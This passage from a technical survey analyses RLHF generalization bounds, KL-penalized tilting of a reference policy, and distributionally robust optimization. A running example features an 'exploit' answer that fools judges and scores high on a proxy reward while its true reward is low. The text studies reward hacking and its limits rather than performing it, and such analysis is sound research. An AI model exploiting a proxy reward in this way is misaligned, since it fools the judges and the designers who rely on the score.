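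*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives generalization bounds from algorithmic stability instead of PAC-Bayes theory. Algorithmic stability measures how much the learned policy changes when one training prompt is replaced. If replacing any one prompt barely changes the policy, the average score on the training prompts must be close to the expected score on new ones.

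They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, that the policy is the reference tilted by such a sum, and that the learner sees the true reward of each response. The target policy is then optimal for each prompt, not only on average, and the training objective has zero slope at the correct weights whichever prompts the learner draws. If the prompts vary enough to identify every weight, the learner recovers the correct weights exactly from a finite sample.

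Real prompts may not vary that much, so Li and colleagues study a weaker condition, under which the training data cover nearly all the directions in which features vary, and the uncovered part shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The learned policy's shortfall then falls as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. It depends on how evenly the data cover the directions, but not explicitly on the number of features. Simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions agreed with the predicted rate.

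The guarantees for actual training algorithms are weaker. With n prompts, ordinary gradient ascent needs about n² steps to match the 1/√n rate, and stochastic gradient ascent needs about n⁴. For 1,000 prompts, that is roughly a million steps for the ordinary version and a trillion for the stochastic one.

In this analysis, the KL penalty determines how far the best policy tilts away from the reference. But the target also contains the penalty, as in Tang and colleagues' bounds. The analysis has no counterpart to the reward-shift error because the learner sees the true reward. Li and colleagues warn that applying their guarantees without accounting for model misspecification could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

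### A useful bound for a trained model

The bounds so far involve quantities that are unknown or far too large for a model with billions of parameters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives informative bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The rewards were verifiable, meaning that a program checked each answer, for example by running code against tests.

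Their hypotheses are updates to the base model, and the prior gives higher probability to updates with shorter descriptions. In principle, the prior probability of an update *h* is proportional to 2 to the power −L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *h*. Nobody can compute L in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit, C(h). It follows that

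log(1/P(h)) ≤ C(h) log 2 + 2 log C(h).

The last term accounts for marking where the description ends. Q puts all its probability on one update, so the parameter KL equals log(1/P(h)). The argument is a union bound that gives updates with shorter descriptions a larger share of the failure probability.

A PAC-Bayes proof needs random data whose distribution is the same for every hypothesis, but responses are sampled from a distribution that depends on the update. Zhu and colleagues solve this by choosing each token with Gumbel noise, as London and Sandler did for actions. The response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update. The usual argument works because the distributions of prompts and noise do not depend on the update.

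With n training prompts and k responses to each, the expected accuracy on new prompts is, with probability at least 1 − ε, at least the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k) × √( ( C(h) log 2 + 2 log C(h) + log(2/ε) )/(2n) ).

To make this margin small, Zhu and colleagues had to compress the update to less than a kilobyte. They trained a teacher model with a moderately large adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to the frozen base model. They then trained a student with a far smaller adapter to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in the student's own answers. The student's adapter has only 3,984 trainable numbers, and after training each took one of five values. They chose the number of values from ten options, and recording that choice added four bits to the description.

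| Domain | Training prompts | Update size in bits | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

The margins in the table come from their formula with a failure probability of 5%. They include 0.022 to allow for measuring accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 of the prompts, with 64 responses each. They match the reported gap of 6 to 11 percentage points between the guarantees and the student's accuracy. The guarantees exceed the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points.

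The compressed students kept between 84% and 97% of the teachers' accuracy. Training the tiny adapter directly, without a teacher, lowered the guarantees by 15% on average, and standard adapters on the same model gave no informative guarantee.

A held-out test would have given a tighter guarantee. Each training run used at most 12,800 different prompts (200 batches of 64) and left most of the data unused. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound with no description-length term for a model chosen independently of the test prompts. With 4,096 unused prompts and 64 responses to each, this bound has a margin of 0.024, and it would also apply to the more accurate teacher. The PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when a developer cannot spare data for a test or wants to know why a trained model generalizes.

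Both kinds of bound require data that did not influence the base model. Several of the data sets are public collections of questions, so the base model may have been pretrained on some of them. If it was, the prior depends on the sample and the bounds are no longer guaranteed to hold.

The main guarantee also covers only new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. For other domains, Zhu and colleagues used the held-out bound with labelled prompts from the new domain. The guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's accuracy in nine of the twelve pairs of training and test domains. Training on mathematics transferred best. After training on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was four points below the base model's accuracy.

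### A guarantee without a KL penalty

Zhu and colleagues trained the teachers without a KL penalty. Their guarantee does not require one, because it depends on the final update only through its description length and measured accuracy, however the developer finds that update. A KL penalty would improve the guarantee only if it led to an update with a shorter description or higher measured accuracy.

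A short update can change the responses a lot. An update of 3,426 bits can have a parameter KL of up to about 2,400, and the data-processing inequality guarantees only that the response KL is no larger than that. In the running example, a policy that always chooses the exploit has a response KL of just 6.9.

The guarantee can also be for a reward other than the one used in training. For database queries, Zhu and colleagues trained with a reward of 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed answer, but their main guarantee covered the proportion of correct results. A developer can obtain a guarantee for any bounded reward that a program can measure on the prompts.

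In the programming domain, that reward is 1 if the code passes the tests supplied with the task, even if it fails on other inputs. The guarantee therefore concerns how often the model's code will pass such tests on new tasks. A larger set of prompts would make the guarantee more precise but would not improve the tests.

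## Whether the PAC-Bayes argument covers a proxy reward

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the gap between an average over a sample and its expected value. To use the same proof for a proxy reward, we would replace hypotheses with actions, the prior P with the reference π0, and R(θ) − r(θ) with the proxy error Δ(a). The variational formula works for either kind of error. The doubtful step is the proof's first inequality, by which a large error is exponentially unlikely for any single hypothesis.

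### What the proof assumes about errors

The empirical risk of a hypothesis fixed in advance is right on average. Some samples make it look better than it is and others make it look worse. The exploit in the running example has a proxy error of 12 however many times the trainer scores it. Suppose we split the error into a systematic part μ(a) and a remainder that averages zero. The proof then applies to the remainder, and the bound becomes

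E_π[Δ] ≤ E_π[μ] + (the usual terms).

The systematic part of the proxy's error, μ, remains in the bound as E_π[μ]. If μ is larger for the actions that the proxy favours, E_π[μ] rises as the policy moves towards them, and the usual terms of the bound do not account for this increase.

The proof also relies on the empirical risk being an average of n independent losses, because independent errors tend to cancel. A proxy error is a single number for each action, and one cause can produce errors in thousands of actions. If human raters prefer confident prose, the reward model may overrate every confident answer.

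A PAC-Bayes learner can bound the likely size of the errors without knowing the true risks, because the error of each hypothesis has a scale of at most C/(2√n) when losses lie between 0 and C. A developer has no such formula for Δ, because its size depends on the true reward V. More data also reduces the scale of PAC-Bayes errors, but more scores from the same reward model do not change Δ.

### Arbitrary priors and safe references

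The prior in a PAC-Bayes bound can be any distribution that does not depend on the data, and a poor choice only widens the margin. In the earlier example with 10,000 observations, Alquier's formula gives a margin of 0.022 when the prior probability of the chosen predictor is one in a thousand, and 0.029 when it is one in a million. Even a prior that puts most of its probability on terrible predictors would give a valid guarantee, though a weaker one.

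A reference policy has to meet a higher standard, because the KL penalty keeps the new policy close to it. The penalty is zero at the reference, however the reference behaves. Suppose the reference in the running example gave the exploit a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001, and gave the ordinary answer a probability of 0.8. The reference's expected true reward would be −0.9. Tilting with β = 1 would lower the expected true reward to −3.9, and every other value of β would also do worse than the reference.

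*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) applies the square-root bound on averages to a fixed proxy error, which makes the dependence on the reference explicit. The bound limits only the error added by moving away from the reference. The reference's own error, E_π0[Δ], remains in full, and the paper notes that the bound does not guarantee any improvement at the task.

A uniform distribution over all strings of text would be a valid prior but a useless reference policy, because it almost always produces gibberish. A language model trained on human writing is a better reference because its typical outputs are reasonably good and because most of that writing was not written to score well on a reward model. These advantages depend on the particular reference and do not follow from PAC-Bayes theory.

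### A bound for random proxy errors

There is a case in which the argument does transfer. Let the set of actions be finite, fix the reference π0, and suppose that Δ is a random function drawn independently of π0. At each action its mean is zero and it is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

E_Δ[ exp(tΔ(a)) ] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t.

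The errors of different actions may depend on each other. "Random" here means that the reward model has a particular set of errors and the designer doesn't know which.

Fix t > 0 before the draw. The inequality holds for each action, so it also holds on average under π0. Because π0 does not depend on Δ, the two averages can change places:

E_Δ[ E_π0[ exp(tΔ) ] ] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2).

The variational formula with h = tΔ turns the inner average into the exponential of a supremum over policies:

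E_Δ[ exp( sup over π of { tE_π[Δ] − KL(π‖π0) } − t²σ²/2 ) ] ≤ 1.

By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − ε, every policy π satisfies

E_π[Δ] ≤ tσ²/2 + ( KL(π‖π0) + log(1/ε) )/t.

The best t for a given KL divergence is √(2(KL + log(1/ε)))/σ, which makes the bound σ√(2(KL + log(1/ε))). For σ = 1, a KL divergence of 2 and ε = 0.05, the policy's average proxy error is at most about 3.2. The designer has to choose t in advance, so this figure holds only if t was chosen for a KL divergence of 2. With the same t, the bound for a policy with a KL divergence of 10 is 5.7, compared with 5.1 for the best t.

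The bound holds for all policies simultaneously, so it still applies when the policy is chosen with full knowledge of U. Since V = U − Δ, the expected true reward is at least the expected proxy reward minus KL(π‖π0)/t, minus a constant. The policy that maximizes this lower bound is the reference policy tilted by the proxy reward, with β = 1/t. This justifies penalizing the KL divergence between distributions over actions to account for misspecification error.

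The two closest published results concern other problems. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) studies an analyst who computes many statistics and reports one. If the errors have mean zero and are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the average error of the reported statistic is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the statistics. Mutual information measures how strongly the choice depends on the noise. It is at most the average KL divergence between the analyst's selection probabilities and a fixed distribution π0, so the paper's theorem implies the average version of the bound above, without the log(1/ε) term.

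*PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012) contains a general theorem that holds with high probability for any bounded random function whose value at each point has Gaussian-type tails. If we substitute actions for its hypotheses and choose the units of reward well, it gives a limit of about 4.0 in the numerical case above. This is looser than 3.2, but the theorem doesn't require choosing t and covers every KL divergence with the same settings.

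Russo and Zou also show that a bound of this form can be nearly exact. When the errors are independent and normal and the analyst picks the largest of m statistics, I = log m, and the bound σ√(2 log m) approaches the true average error as m grows. For a thousand statistics with σ = 1, the bound is 3.7 and the true value is 3.2. If the analyst instead picks at random from the top hundred, the bound falls to 2.1 and the true value to about 1.8.

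*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives a similar limit, σ√(2KL), for a single fixed function. But its σ describes how much the function varies across actions drawn from the reference, and only the action is random.

### A penalty that does not fade

The PAC-Bayes bound is the special case σ = C/(2√n). In the earlier example with a thousand predictors and 10,000 observations, σ was 0.005, the best λ was about 890 and the penalty strength was 0.0011. With proxy errors of scale 1 and everything else the same, the best t is about 4.4, which gives a penalty strength of 0.22. This penalty strength does not fall as the trainer scores more responses, because the proxy's errors are drawn only once.

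To shrink σ, the designer would need more draws of the error itself. Averaging 25 reward models with independent errors would divide σ by five. But models that learn from the same comparisons, or from people with the same habits of judgement, share many errors, which averaging does not remove.

The random-error bound also gives less support for a strong penalty than it may seem to. Suppose there are very many actions, and that under the reference the true rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations τ and σ. Tilting with β = 1/t raises the expected true reward to tτ². The bound guarantees at least

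tτ²/2 − log(1/ε)/t.

Both expressions increase with t, so a weaker penalty improves both the true reward and its guarantee as long as the normal approximation holds. The error grows too, but the expected proxy reward grows faster than the allowance for error. This is the regressional case of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the proxy improves the true reward, but by less than it improves the proxy reward. A finite penalty becomes best only when further departures from the reference add little proxy reward relative to their KL divergence, for example because the rewards have a ceiling.

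Russo and Zou's simulation of Gibbs selection shows a drawback of a penalty in this setting. An analyst has 101,000 statistics, of which 1,000 contain a real signal, and reports 100 of them. Choosing the 100 by sampling with exponential weights gave considerably less bias than reporting the largest 100, but it also found fewer real signals when the signals were of intermediate strength.

The derivation also assumes that the errors average zero for fixed true rewards, as measurement noise does. If the designer has already applied Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction properly, the errors instead average zero given the observed proxy rewards. Any policy computed from U then has an expected error of zero, so a designer who cares only about the expected true reward should maximize U without a penalty.

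### Where the random-error model breaks down

**Errors with a common direction.** The designer may not know which answers a reward model overrates, but often knows something about the pattern. If human judges tend to favour long answers, the reward model's errors on long answers have a positive mean. Subtracting an estimate of this length bias would restore the assumption for length, but not for features that nobody has thought of. For those, the designer must assume that overrating and underrating are equally likely, which is hard to defend for a reward model that learned to predict human approval.

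The bound breaks when the optimizer can find a feature whose errors are much larger than σ. Skilful search alone does not break it, since the bound covers policies chosen with full knowledge of Δ. In the running example, the root-mean-square proxy error under the reference is 0.38, and a designer might use this as σ. For the policy with β = 0.25, which has a KL divergence of 2.66, the bound would then be 1.3 at a failure probability of 5%, but the actual average error is 3.8. The exploit's error is more than 30 times this σ, which is practically impossible under the model. A σ measured on typical answers describes only their errors, and the optimizer moves away from those answers.

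Features also matter because a trained language model answers new prompts whose rewards it has never seen. If the errors on a new prompt have mean zero and are independent of everything in training, the model cannot have learned to exploit them, and its expected proxy error there is zero at any KL divergence. Over-optimization that persists on new prompts must therefore involve some pattern in the errors, such as a bonus for length, that the model learns on one prompt and uses on another. The bound still applies if the strength and direction of that pattern are random with mean zero, but then one unlucky draw affects every prompt at once.

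The reference must be independent of the errors Δ, just as Flynn and colleagues require a PAC-Bayes prior to be chosen before seeing any data. Suppose a thousand actions have independent standard normal errors, and the reference always chooses the most overrated one. For a policy equal to this reference, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.4 on the error, which should be exceeded at most 5% of the time. In fact, the error averages 3.2 and exceeds the limit in more than 99.9% of draws.

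Real references are less extreme, but developers often fine-tune them on answers that people wrote or selected to meet the same guidelines that the reward model's judges follow. If these people and the judges share a mistaken preference, the reference already produces the answers that the reward model overrates. Training the two models on separate samples removes the dependence caused by chance features of a sample, but not the dependence caused by the shared preference.

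Resetting the reference during training has the same effect. After one round, the new reference is a function of U and therefore of Δ. The bound remains valid if the designer measures the KL divergence from the original reference, but not from each new one. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the original model as the reference in every round, although they do so to optimize the original KL-penalized objective.

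### The reward model as an estimate from finite data

The best partial defence of the PAC-Bayes argument is that part of Δ comes from sampling error in the preference data. A penalty that keeps the policy near well-sampled responses should protect against that part, much as it does in off-policy learning.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out a version of this defence. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that people compare answers according to the Bradley–Terry model:

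probability of preferring *a* to *b* = 1/(1 + exp(V(b) − V(a))).

The learner finds the weights that make n recorded comparisons most likely. The error in these weights shrinks as √(d/n), but only in directions that the comparisons cover. If the answers within each comparison never differ in a particular feature, the data contain no information about that feature's weight.

Simply maximizing the estimated reward can therefore fail. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem with four actions in which this greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every n > 1. Their own convergence result excludes such a failure when the comparisons cover all directions well, so the example depends on leaving some direction badly covered. They then consider a pessimistic learner, which collects all the weights that are statistically compatible with the data and chooses the policy whose expected reward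 is highest under the least favourable of them. Its loss falls as 1/√n in the same problem. In general, the loss is at most

(error in the weights) × (how poorly the data cover the best policy).

The data do not have to cover bad policies, because the pessimistic learner avoids policies it cannot evaluate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

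The guarantee depends on the largest possible reward through a factor γ. Raising that maximum from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same error by almost 900. The number grows this quickly because people almost always prefer an answer that is far better than the other, so their choice gives little information about how much better it is.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest that their analysis gives a reason for penalties that keep a language model close to its original policy, and so within the range the data covers. The support is indirect, because their pessimistic learner subtracts an uncertainty term that depends on the features of the compared answers, and KL divergence can be a poor substitute for that term. A policy that always gives one common, well-studied answer may have a high KL divergence but little uncertainty, while a policy that makes a very rare answer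 more likely can have a low KL divergence but high uncertainty.

Xiong and colleagues include the KL penalty in the objective, so the best policy is the reference policy tilted by the true reward. They do this partly because pure reward maximization can destroy qualities that the reward omits. For instance, a model that maximizes a safety reward may refuse to answer anything. They note that existing offline methods need comparisons covering the whole space of prompts and responses to reach the best policy, which is hardly possible because the number of responses grows exponentially with their length. Their own offline method is efficient without complete coverage, but it uses pessimistic reward estimates in addition to the KL penalty. They also analyse methods that improve coverage by continuing to collect comparisons on the current policy's answers.

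### When the KL penalty replaces pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives the KL penalty a larger statistical role, showing that the explicit pessimism is unnecessary when the target contains this penalty. The learner can treat its estimated reward as correct and tilt the reference by it. This works because tilting limits the density ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference. When the comparisons come from the reference, the policy therefore can't put much weight on responses that were extremely rare in the data.

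The amount of data required also falls. To come within a small distance δ of the best penalized objective, the learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/δ, whereas a loss that falls as 1/√n requires 1/δ². The identity behind exponential tilting explains the difference. If the estimated reward is wrong by at most ζ for every response, tilting by it instead of by the true reward lowers the penalized true objective by at most

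ζ²/(2β).

Halving the error in the reward therefore divides this limit by four. Since estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√n, its square shrinks as 1/n.

This is the most favourable result for the PAC-Bayes analogy, because the penalty is on the response distribution and controls the effect of learning from a finite sample. But the protection weakens quickly as β decreases. The maximum density ratio is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) constructs problems that show why coverage remains important. In these problems, the expected number of informative observations about a pair of actions is inversely proportional to a coverage coefficient. The construction allows coefficients of up to 74 for β = 0.1 and does not work for β = 1.

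The target in these theorems includes the KL penalty, as in the earlier bounds for RLHF, so the theorems do not justify any particular β. A designer who wants only true reward and uses the penalty to guard against estimation error should weaken the penalty as the preference data grow, as in PAC-Bayes theory.

Li and colleagues argue that the coverage conditions used by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao and by Xiong and colleagues rarely hold for real features in high dimensions. They also object that these analyses treat policy training as an exact calculation, which leaves out the behaviour of the training process.

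### Errors in the judgements and in the model class

The guarantees for preference learning assume that people's choices follow the true reward. In the running example, the true reward of the exploit is 11 points below that of the good answer. Judges who followed the Bradley–Terry model for V would prefer the exploit about once in 60,000 comparisons, and a reward model would need very few examples to learn that it is bad. But if the exploit fools the judges so that they choose according to U, they prefer it 73% of the time. More comparisons then estimate U more accurately. The theorems still hold with U in place of the true reward, but the exploit's proxy error remains 12.

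A second assumption, realizability, requires the set of reward functions that the learner considers to contain the true one. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop it. Their learner chooses actions over T rounds and observes the true reward of each with some noise, but every candidate function may be wrong. Let ζ be the largest error of the best candidate over all contexts and actions. Compared with the reference tilted by the true reward, the learner's total shortfall is at most of order

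(1/β) × ( statistical term + Tζ² ).

The statistical term depends on the number and complexity of the candidates. If it grows only logarithmically with T, its contribution per round goes to zero as T grows. The other term allows a loss of order ζ²/β in every round, however large T is. This loss has the same form as the limit in the previous section, and a larger β reduces it, so here a KL penalty does limit the damage from an error that more data cannot remove.

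The drawback is that ζ measures the worst-case error over all actions, so an error on a response that almost never occurs counts in full. For the running example's fixed proxy, ζ is 12 and the limit ζ²/(2β) at β = 1 is 72, while the actual shortfall in the penalized true objective is about 0.07. Hong and colleagues' algorithm also requires the value of ζ, although they describe how a search over candidate values could remove this requirement. They leave open whether similar guarantees hold when the error is measured only on actions the policy takes, or when reward errors have heavy tails.

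## Exponential tilting as protection against a worst case

The arguments so far rely on an assumption about how errors arise, such as a random sample or a random proxy error with mean zero. Distributionally robust optimization needs no such assumption. The decision-maker specifies a set of distributions that might be true and optimizes for the worst of them. If the set contains every distribution within a given KL divergence of an estimate, the worst one is an exponentially tilted version of that estimate. The same mathematics gives a guarantee for a proxy error that is fixed instead of random.

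### The worst distribution in a KL ball

Let L be a decision's loss, which depends on an uncertain outcome, and let P now be an estimate of the outcome's distribution. The KL ball of radius ρ around P contains every distribution Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. A robust decision-maker picks the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the ball.

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that the highest expected loss is

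max over Q in the ball of E_Q[L] = min over α > 0 of { α log E_P[exp(L/α)] + αρ }.

Half of the proof is the change-of-measure inequality with t = 1/α. For every Q in the ball,

E_Q[L] ≤ α log E_P[exp(L/α)] + α KL(Q‖P) ≤ α log E_P[exp(L/α)] + αρ,

so each α gives an upper limit. For the other half, let Q_α be P tilted by L/α, which makes the first inequality an equality. As α falls, Q_α moves away from P. When its KL divergence from P equals ρ, the second inequality is an equality too. The upper limit is then the actual expected loss under Q_α, which must be the worst distribution in the ball.

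Suppose P gives a 1% probability to an event that causes a loss of 1, and ρ = 0.1. The best α is about 0.46. Tilting multiplies the odds of the event by exp(1/α) ≈ 8.7, which raises its probability to about 8%. A decision-maker who relies on P would not pay 0.05 for insurance, because the expected loss is only 0.01, but the robust decision-maker would, because the worst-case expected loss is about 0.08. Once ρ reaches log 100 ≈ 4.6, the ball contains a distribution under which the event is certain, and the minimum is approached as α → 0.

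Hu and Hong show that if the goal is to minimize the probability of a bad event, the robust problem has the same solution as the ordinary one, because a higher probability under P also means a higher worst-case probability. A limit on the worst-case probability becomes a stricter limit on the probability under P. In the insurance case, keeping the event's probability below 8% for every distribution in the ball means keeping it below about 1% under P.

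They also find that the worst-case expected loss is infinite, however small the ball is, unless the loss has a light upper tail, meaning that E_P[exp(sL)] is finite for some s > 0.

### Choosing the radius

*Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* shows that divergence balls arise as confidence sets for unknown probabilities. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the usual 95% confidence set has a radius of about 1.92/n after n observations. If the estimate is 1%, the worst-case probability in that set is about 1.7% after 1,000 observations and 1.06% after 100,000. Such a ball protects against sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate, like a PAC-Bayes margin.

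A decision-maker who fears that the model is wrong in some other way has to set the radius ρ by judgement. Hu and Hong say that there may be no practical guidelines for choosing it, and that they know of no way to derive a confidence set from data when the distribution is continuous.

One can also relate the radius to a tail of the loss distribution. The minimum over α with ρ = log(1/q) is the entropic value-at-risk, a measure from finance. It is at least as high as the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases, and can be much higher. For q = 5%, the radius is about 3.0, which allows the 1% event a probability of up to 77%, so the entropic value-at-risk is about 0.77. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is only 0.2, since the event accounts for a fifth of them.

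### Tilted losses and robust control

A decision-maker can fix α instead of ρ, so that the adversary pays for KL divergence at a set price. For training predictors, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, propose minimizing the tilted empirical risk,

(1/t) log( (1/N) Σ exp(t L_i) ),

where L_i is the loss on the i-th of N examples and t = 1/α. By the variational formula, for t > 0 this is the highest weighted average loss that an adversary can reach by reweighting the examples, minus 1/t times the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights.

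Four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 have an average loss of 0.325. For t = 1, the tilted risk is 0.41 and the adversary gives the worst example a weight of 0.45. For t = 5, the tilted risk is 0.73 and the weight is 0.97. As t grows further, only the worst example matters. A negative t instead reduces the influence of outliers. The version for a whole distribution is the entropic risk, which the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) links to the variational formula. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) traces the entropic risk to Howard and Matheson's 1972 work on decisions.

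If a developer trained a reward model on human comparisons with this loss, it would give more weight to the comparisons that the model predicts worst. That could help with a neglected kind of prompt, but it would also amplify the judges' mistakes. The loss would do little to prevent the exploit in the running example. If no comparison includes the exploit, the adversary cannot add one without making the KL divergence infinite. If the judges consistently prefer the exploit, the reward model predicts those comparisons well and the adversary gives them little weight.

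A ball based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, can include distributions that give probability to unseen outcomes. The 2026 paper on Wasserstein distributionally robust regret optimization applies this distance to RLHF.

Economists have used the KL version for errors that more data do not remove. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, study a decision-maker who has an approximate model of the economy and fears that the data come from a distorted version of it. The decision-maker plays a zero-sum game against an adversary who picks the distortion, with relative entropy limiting how large it can be. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* separates this fear from ambiguity about which model in a given family is right.

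QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture based on Hansen and Sargent's work, distinguishes "constraint preferences", which fix the radius ρ, from "multiplier preferences", which fix the coefficient α of the KL penalty. The two can lead to different decisions. At α = 0.46, going without insurance has a penalized worst-case loss of 0.034, which is less than the 0.05 premium, so the decision-maker doesn't insure. The same person would insure if ρ were fixed at 0.1 instead.

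In robust control, the decision-maker knows the loss function but may have the wrong probabilities, whereas the designer of a proxy reward does not know the loss function.

### The adversary's tilt and the chooser's tilt

In robust optimization, an adversary tilts the outcomes towards high loss, and a KL term with weight α limits how far it tilts them. Raising α therefore makes the decision-maker less cautious. In KL-penalized choice, the KL term instead limits how far the chooser tilts its own actions towards high reward, so raising its weight β makes the chooser more cautious.

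The two tilts give the exploit very different probabilities in the running example of the ordinary, good and exploiting answers. An adversary who tilts the reference probabilities to lower the expected true reward, with α = 1, would raise the exploit's probability from 0.1% to 96%. A chooser who tilts them by the proxy reward, with β = 1, would raise it from 0.1% to 0.6%.

The duality for KL balls also gives no reason to stay near a reference distribution or to act at random. The robust decision-maker buys insurance with probability 1. So the resemblance between its formula and the one in robust optimization is not enough to justify KL-penalized choice.

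There is a more useful connection. Since U = V + Δ,

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(Δ/β).

The first factor tilts the policy towards true reward, and the second tilts it towards proxy error. In the second factor, the chooser acts like the adversary in robust optimization, with Δ as the loss, so the same inequality bounds how much error the chooser can find.

### A guarantee for a fixed proxy error

Setting h = Δ/β in the change-of-measure inequality gives, for every policy π,

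E_π[Δ] ≤ β KL(π‖π0) + β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)].

The expected true reward is E_π[U] − E_π[Δ], so

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0) − β log E_π0[exp(Δ/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the KL-penalized objective. The last term depends on the reference, the proxy error and β, but not on π. The policy that maximizes this guarantee is therefore the reference tilted by U/β.

This justifies the KL penalty more directly than PAC-Bayes theory does. The penalty is on the distribution over actions, and the error is a fixed function that may be systematic. The error doesn't have to average to zero or be independent of the reference, and the guarantee has no failure probability. It also holds for all values of β at once, so the designer may choose β after looking at the rewards.

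The last term, which accounts for the proxy error, causes the difficulty. In the bound for random errors, the corresponding term was at most σ²/(2β) because the errors were assumed to have mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails. Here the term can be much larger. For the running example, the exponential moment is 0.999 + 0.001 × exp(12/β), which gives the following results.

| β | Optimal penalized reward | Cost of proxy error | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
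|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.102 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.023 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.076 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.676 | −0.55 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 5.098 | −4.93 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.263 | 8.546 | −8.28 | 0.11 |

At every finite β, the guarantee is lower than the reference's own true reward of 0.09. A designer who wanted the highest guarantee would therefore keep the reference and ignore the proxy, even though mild tilting would help.

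The true reward exceeds the guarantee by exactly β KL(π‖π_Δ), where π_Δ is the reference tilted by Δ/β alone. At β = 1, the gap is large because π_Δ chooses the exploit 99.4% of the time and the actual policy chooses it 0.6% of the time. For the tilted policy, the guarantee is exact only if every action has the same true reward, in which case all differences in proxy reward are errors.

The bound at β = 1 is pessimistic partly because it uses the same number as the tilt. The inequality holds for any multiplier, and the best one for this policy, about 3.4, raises the guaranteed true reward from −4.93 to −0.14, which is still worse than the reference.

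### When the guarantee favours the proxy

For large β, expanding both logarithms gives

guarantee ≈ E_π0[V] + ( Var_π0(U) − Var_π0(Δ) )/(2β).

Mild tilting therefore has a better guarantee than the reference if the proxy reward varies more than the proxy error does across typical actions. In the running example, the variance of U is 0.094 and the variance of Δ is 0.144, so the condition fails.

The guarantee would support using the proxy if the exploit were ten times rarer. Suppose the reference gives the exploit a probability of 0.0001 and the ordinary answer 0.8999. The reference's expected true reward is then 0.099, and the guarantee peaks at 0.105, when β ≈ 4.5. The actual true reward at this β is 0.12. The best β, about 0.33, would yield 0.54, but the guarantee there is strongly negative. So even when the guarantee supports using the proxy, the β that maximizes the guarantee may make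 the penalty more than ten times too strong.

### A game against an altered reward

Several papers on reinforcement learning present the same mathematics as a game. The chooser picks a policy, and an imagined adversary replaces the proxy reward U with another reward r. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, determine which replacements a KL penalty protects against. For a single decision, the adversary may choose any r that satisfies

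E_π0[ exp((U − r)/β) ] ≤ 1.

For every r in this set, the log-moment in the guarantee is at most zero, so E_π[r] is at least E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0). The adversary can bring the expected reward down to exactly this value by choosing

r(a) = U(a) − β log( π(a)/π0(a) ).

This choice is allowed because it makes the exponential moment equal to the average density ratio under the reference, which is one. Maximizing the KL-penalized objective is therefore the same as maximizing the worst-case expected reward over the set.

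The adversary lowers the reward of actions the policy has made more likely and raises the reward of those it has made less likely. For the tilted policy, log(π/π0) equals U/β − log Z, and the worst-case reward is β log Z for every action. In the running example with β = 1, the adversary changes the rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 0.164 each. Brekelmans and colleagues call this an indifference condition because the chooser no longer has a reason to prefer one action to another.

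In this worst case, the adversary makes the proxy uninformative, so nothing the chooser does matters. The exploit poses a quite different problem because its true reward is −10, which makes choosing it far worse than choosing at random.

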